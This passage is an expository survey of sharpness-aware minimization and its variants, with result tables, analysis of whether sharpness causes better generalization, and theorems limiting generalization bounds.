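SAM is designed to minimize the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights $w$. Finding this maximum exactly would be slow, so SAM approximates it by stepping uphill to $w'=w+\rho\,g/\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient at $w$. It then uses the gradient at $w'$ to update $w$.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* reports lower test error on nearly every task tried. The table gives some of the results in percent.

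| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels | 15.2 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 80% noisy labels | 73.8 | 22.1 |

SAM computes an extra gradient at each step, so ordinary training could run for twice as many epochs in the experiments without fine-tuning or noisy labels. Extra computation therefore doesn't explain SAM's gains in those experiments. SAM also lowered sharpness, as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training. In a wide residual network without batch normalization, this eigenvalue was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

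Some of that fall could come from rescaling alone, as the two-weight network shows. Gradient descent with small steps preserves $k=a^2-b^2$, so it can't move toward a flatter copy of the same function. SAM can. Just outside the curve of minima, its uphill step leads to $a'=a+\rho b/N$ and $b'=b+\rho a/N$, where $N=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The prediction there is too high by about $\rho N$, and a downhill step of size $s$ changes $k$ by

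$$\Delta k\approx-2s\,\rho N\,(ab'-ba')=-2s\rho^2k .$$

With $s=0.1$ and $\rho=0.05$, $k$ halves about every 1,400 steps, and the weights drift toward $(1,1)$. Sharpness falls while the network computes the same function, so this part of the decrease in sharpness cannot improve test error.

ASAM, the adaptive version, raises both weights by the same percentage in its uphill step, so $ab'-ba'$ is zero and $k$ stays constant. ASAM usually matched or beat SAM in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, so the gains in accuracy can't come only from moving to flatter copies.

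### SAM in other geometries

Several methods change the shape of the region that SAM searches. Fisher SAM measures distance with the Fisher information matrix, and Riemannian SAM allows any metric. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Fisher geometry may be the most natural setting for such methods. Jang and colleagues' information-geometric regularizer, which also uses the Fisher matrix, performed about as well as SAM.

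In *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization*, Dufort-Labbé, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) learn the geometry during training. They maintain a matrix $U$ that approximates the inverse of the average curvature and update it about every 500 steps. The uphill step becomes $\rho\,Ug/\sqrt{g^\top Ug}$. $U$ also multiplies the gradient in the downhill step, whereas Fisher SAM usually uses an ordinary optimizer for it. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in percent, averaged over five runs. Its results for the learned geometry are from the version based on Newton's method.

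| Network | SGD | Learned geometry only | SAM | Fisher SAM | SAM with learned geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.65 | 76.31 | 76.70 | 76.70 | 77.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.27 | 79.83 | 81.13 | 80.89 | 81.65 |
| Wide residual network | 82.50 | 82.72 | 84.83 | 84.71 | 85.05 |
| PyramidNet-110 | 83.96 | 84.00 | 86.20 | 85.92 | 86.53 |

Fisher geometry alone did not help. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Fisher SAM beat SAM in one of eight comparisons, tied in one and was slightly worse in six. The learned geometry did help, but perhaps not by measuring sharpness better. For ResNet-18 and the wide residual network, it improved SAM by about as much (0.5 and 0.2 points) as it improved ordinary training. An optimizer that takes better downhill steps could produce the same pattern.

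Dufort-Labbé and colleagues explain the gains by what they call potholes, small sharp dips within a wider basin. SAM uses a gradient taken a distance $\rho$ away from the current weights, so it keeps moving back and forth over roughly that distance instead of settling at a minimum, and it can't stay in a pothole narrower than that. With the learned geometry, the distance becomes $\rho/\sqrt{\bar\lambda}$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average curvature in that direction. For $\rho=0.05$ and $\bar\lambda=0.04$, it grows from 0.05 to 0.25, so the weights can escape from wider potholes. The analysis covers a quadratic loss and a two-dimensional example, and it is less clear whether real loss surfaces have many such potholes.

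*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) replaces SAM's fixed radius with a target for how much the uphill step should raise the loss. Jiang and colleagues similarly fixed how much a perturbation degraded the network's performance and recorded the perturbation's size. The 2026 paper's survey of SAM variants also describes Eigen-SAM, which is based on the observation that the gradient need not point in the direction of greatest curvature.

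### Why SAM's gains do not prove that sharpness is the cause

SAM alters the whole course of training, so better accuracy and lower sharpness might both result from the network learning a different function.

Two results from the original SAM experiments suggest that the method does more than minimize its stated objective. The usual gradient formula leaves out terms that account for how the uphill step depends on the weights. Restoring these terms should make the method follow its objective more closely, but it reduced accuracy. Networks also generalized better when each uphill step used a smaller group of examples, although the theory behind SAM concerns the whole training set. Sharpness measured on small groups also predicted the generalization gap better, so the second result may mean that the theory uses the wrong kind of sharpness.

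SAM may improve generalization for other reasons. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues cite work that derives SAM as a special case of penalizing the size of the gradient, which makes the loss change less over short distances. Wen and colleagues mention evidence that SAM favors simpler internal features, which vary along fewer directions. Either effect could both improve generalization and lower sharpness.

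Accuracy and sharpness also do not always change together under SAM, as Kaur and colleagues found with large batches and Mason-Williams and colleagues found with invariant measures. The evidence from Han and colleagues' grokking intervention has the same weakness, because rewarding sharpness also changes other properties of the network.

A more direct test is to change the sharpness without changing the function. In *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) do this by "teleportation", which applies a symmetry to move the weights to another point with the same loss. They first trained 100 three-layer networks on each of three image datasets. The Pearson correlation between sharpness and validation loss was 0.70 on handwritten digits, 0.79 on clothing pictures and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. They measured sharpness as the average loss at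 nearby weights and did not subtract the loss at the trained weights, so part of this correlation may reflect training loss.

They then teleported networks once, at epoch 20 of training on CIFAR-10, and let training continue. Moving to a flatter point improved validation loss only slightly, and moving to a sharper one had no effect. One would expect a larger change if the strong correlation reflected a direct effect of sharpness. Validation loss was only weakly correlated (−0.05 to −0.23) with how strongly the curves of equivalent weights bend, but teleporting to points where they bend more improved the loss more noticeably than teleporting to flatter points did.

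The symmetry used in the experiment preserved the loss only on the batch used for teleportation, so teleporting also disturbed training somewhat. Even a perfect symmetry leaves the function unchanged, so teleportation can test only whether starting from a flatter copy leads later training to a better function. Invariant measures are meant to capture a different version of the hypothesis, that functions that are flat in every copy generalize better, and teleportation can't test it.

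### Why no bound can be tight for every kind of data

There is a limit to how much a better measure could help settle the matter. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, by Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), proves that no bound computed from the trained network and its training set can be close to the true error for every training algorithm and every kind of data.

A small example shows the idea behind the proof. A network is large enough to learn any assignment of two labels to 100,000 images, and it fits all 50,000 images it is trained on. In one case, its labels for the other 50,000 are all correct, so its error over the whole collection is 0%. In another case, the correct labels for those images are random, so about half of its answers on them are wrong and its error over the whole collection is about 25%. The weights and the training set are the same in both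 cases, so the bound must be the same too. Even the best single value for the bound, 12.5%, is off by about 12.5 points in each case.

Gastpar and colleagues make this precise with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a model can label in every possible way. If the training set has at most half that many examples, no estimate of the error can be reliably accurate to within about one eighth. This failure affects roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and data in their construction.

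A second theorem shows that if an algorithm learns some family of problems well, then under certain technical conditions, no estimate of its error can be accurate for all data, even if the estimate uses a complete description of the algorithm. For one class of problems with 11 labels, any estimate comes within about 45 percentage points of the true error at most 60% of the time. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin flip would succeed half the time.

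The theorems do not rule out a tight bound for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data. Gastpar and colleagues say that sharpness might estimate error well for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent from random starting weights, even though it can't do so for all algorithms. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should say which data or algorithms it is meant for. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover, and about whether it is reasonable to want a bound to be tight in every setting.

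A measure can rank networks correctly without being close to their true error. For example, a measure that always equals ten times the error ranks them perfectly. The theorems concern the value of the error, so they don't apply directly to the Kendall correlations in most studies of sharpness.

But the same reasoning also limits rankings. Suppose two networks fit the training set but disagree on new inputs. Which network should rank higher depends on the correct answers for those inputs. A measure computed only from the weights and the training set gives the same ranking whatever those answers are, so the ranking is wrong for some possible answers. For example, the solutions $(3,0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$ both fit the same three training examples, and only unseen data can show which is better.

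The labels in real data are far from arbitrary, and ordinary training reaches only some of the networks that fit them. A sharpness measure could therefore still rank those networks well by how they generalize, but invariance under reparametrization does not guarantee that it will. That depends on whether the solutions that are flat under the measure are the ones that suit the data.
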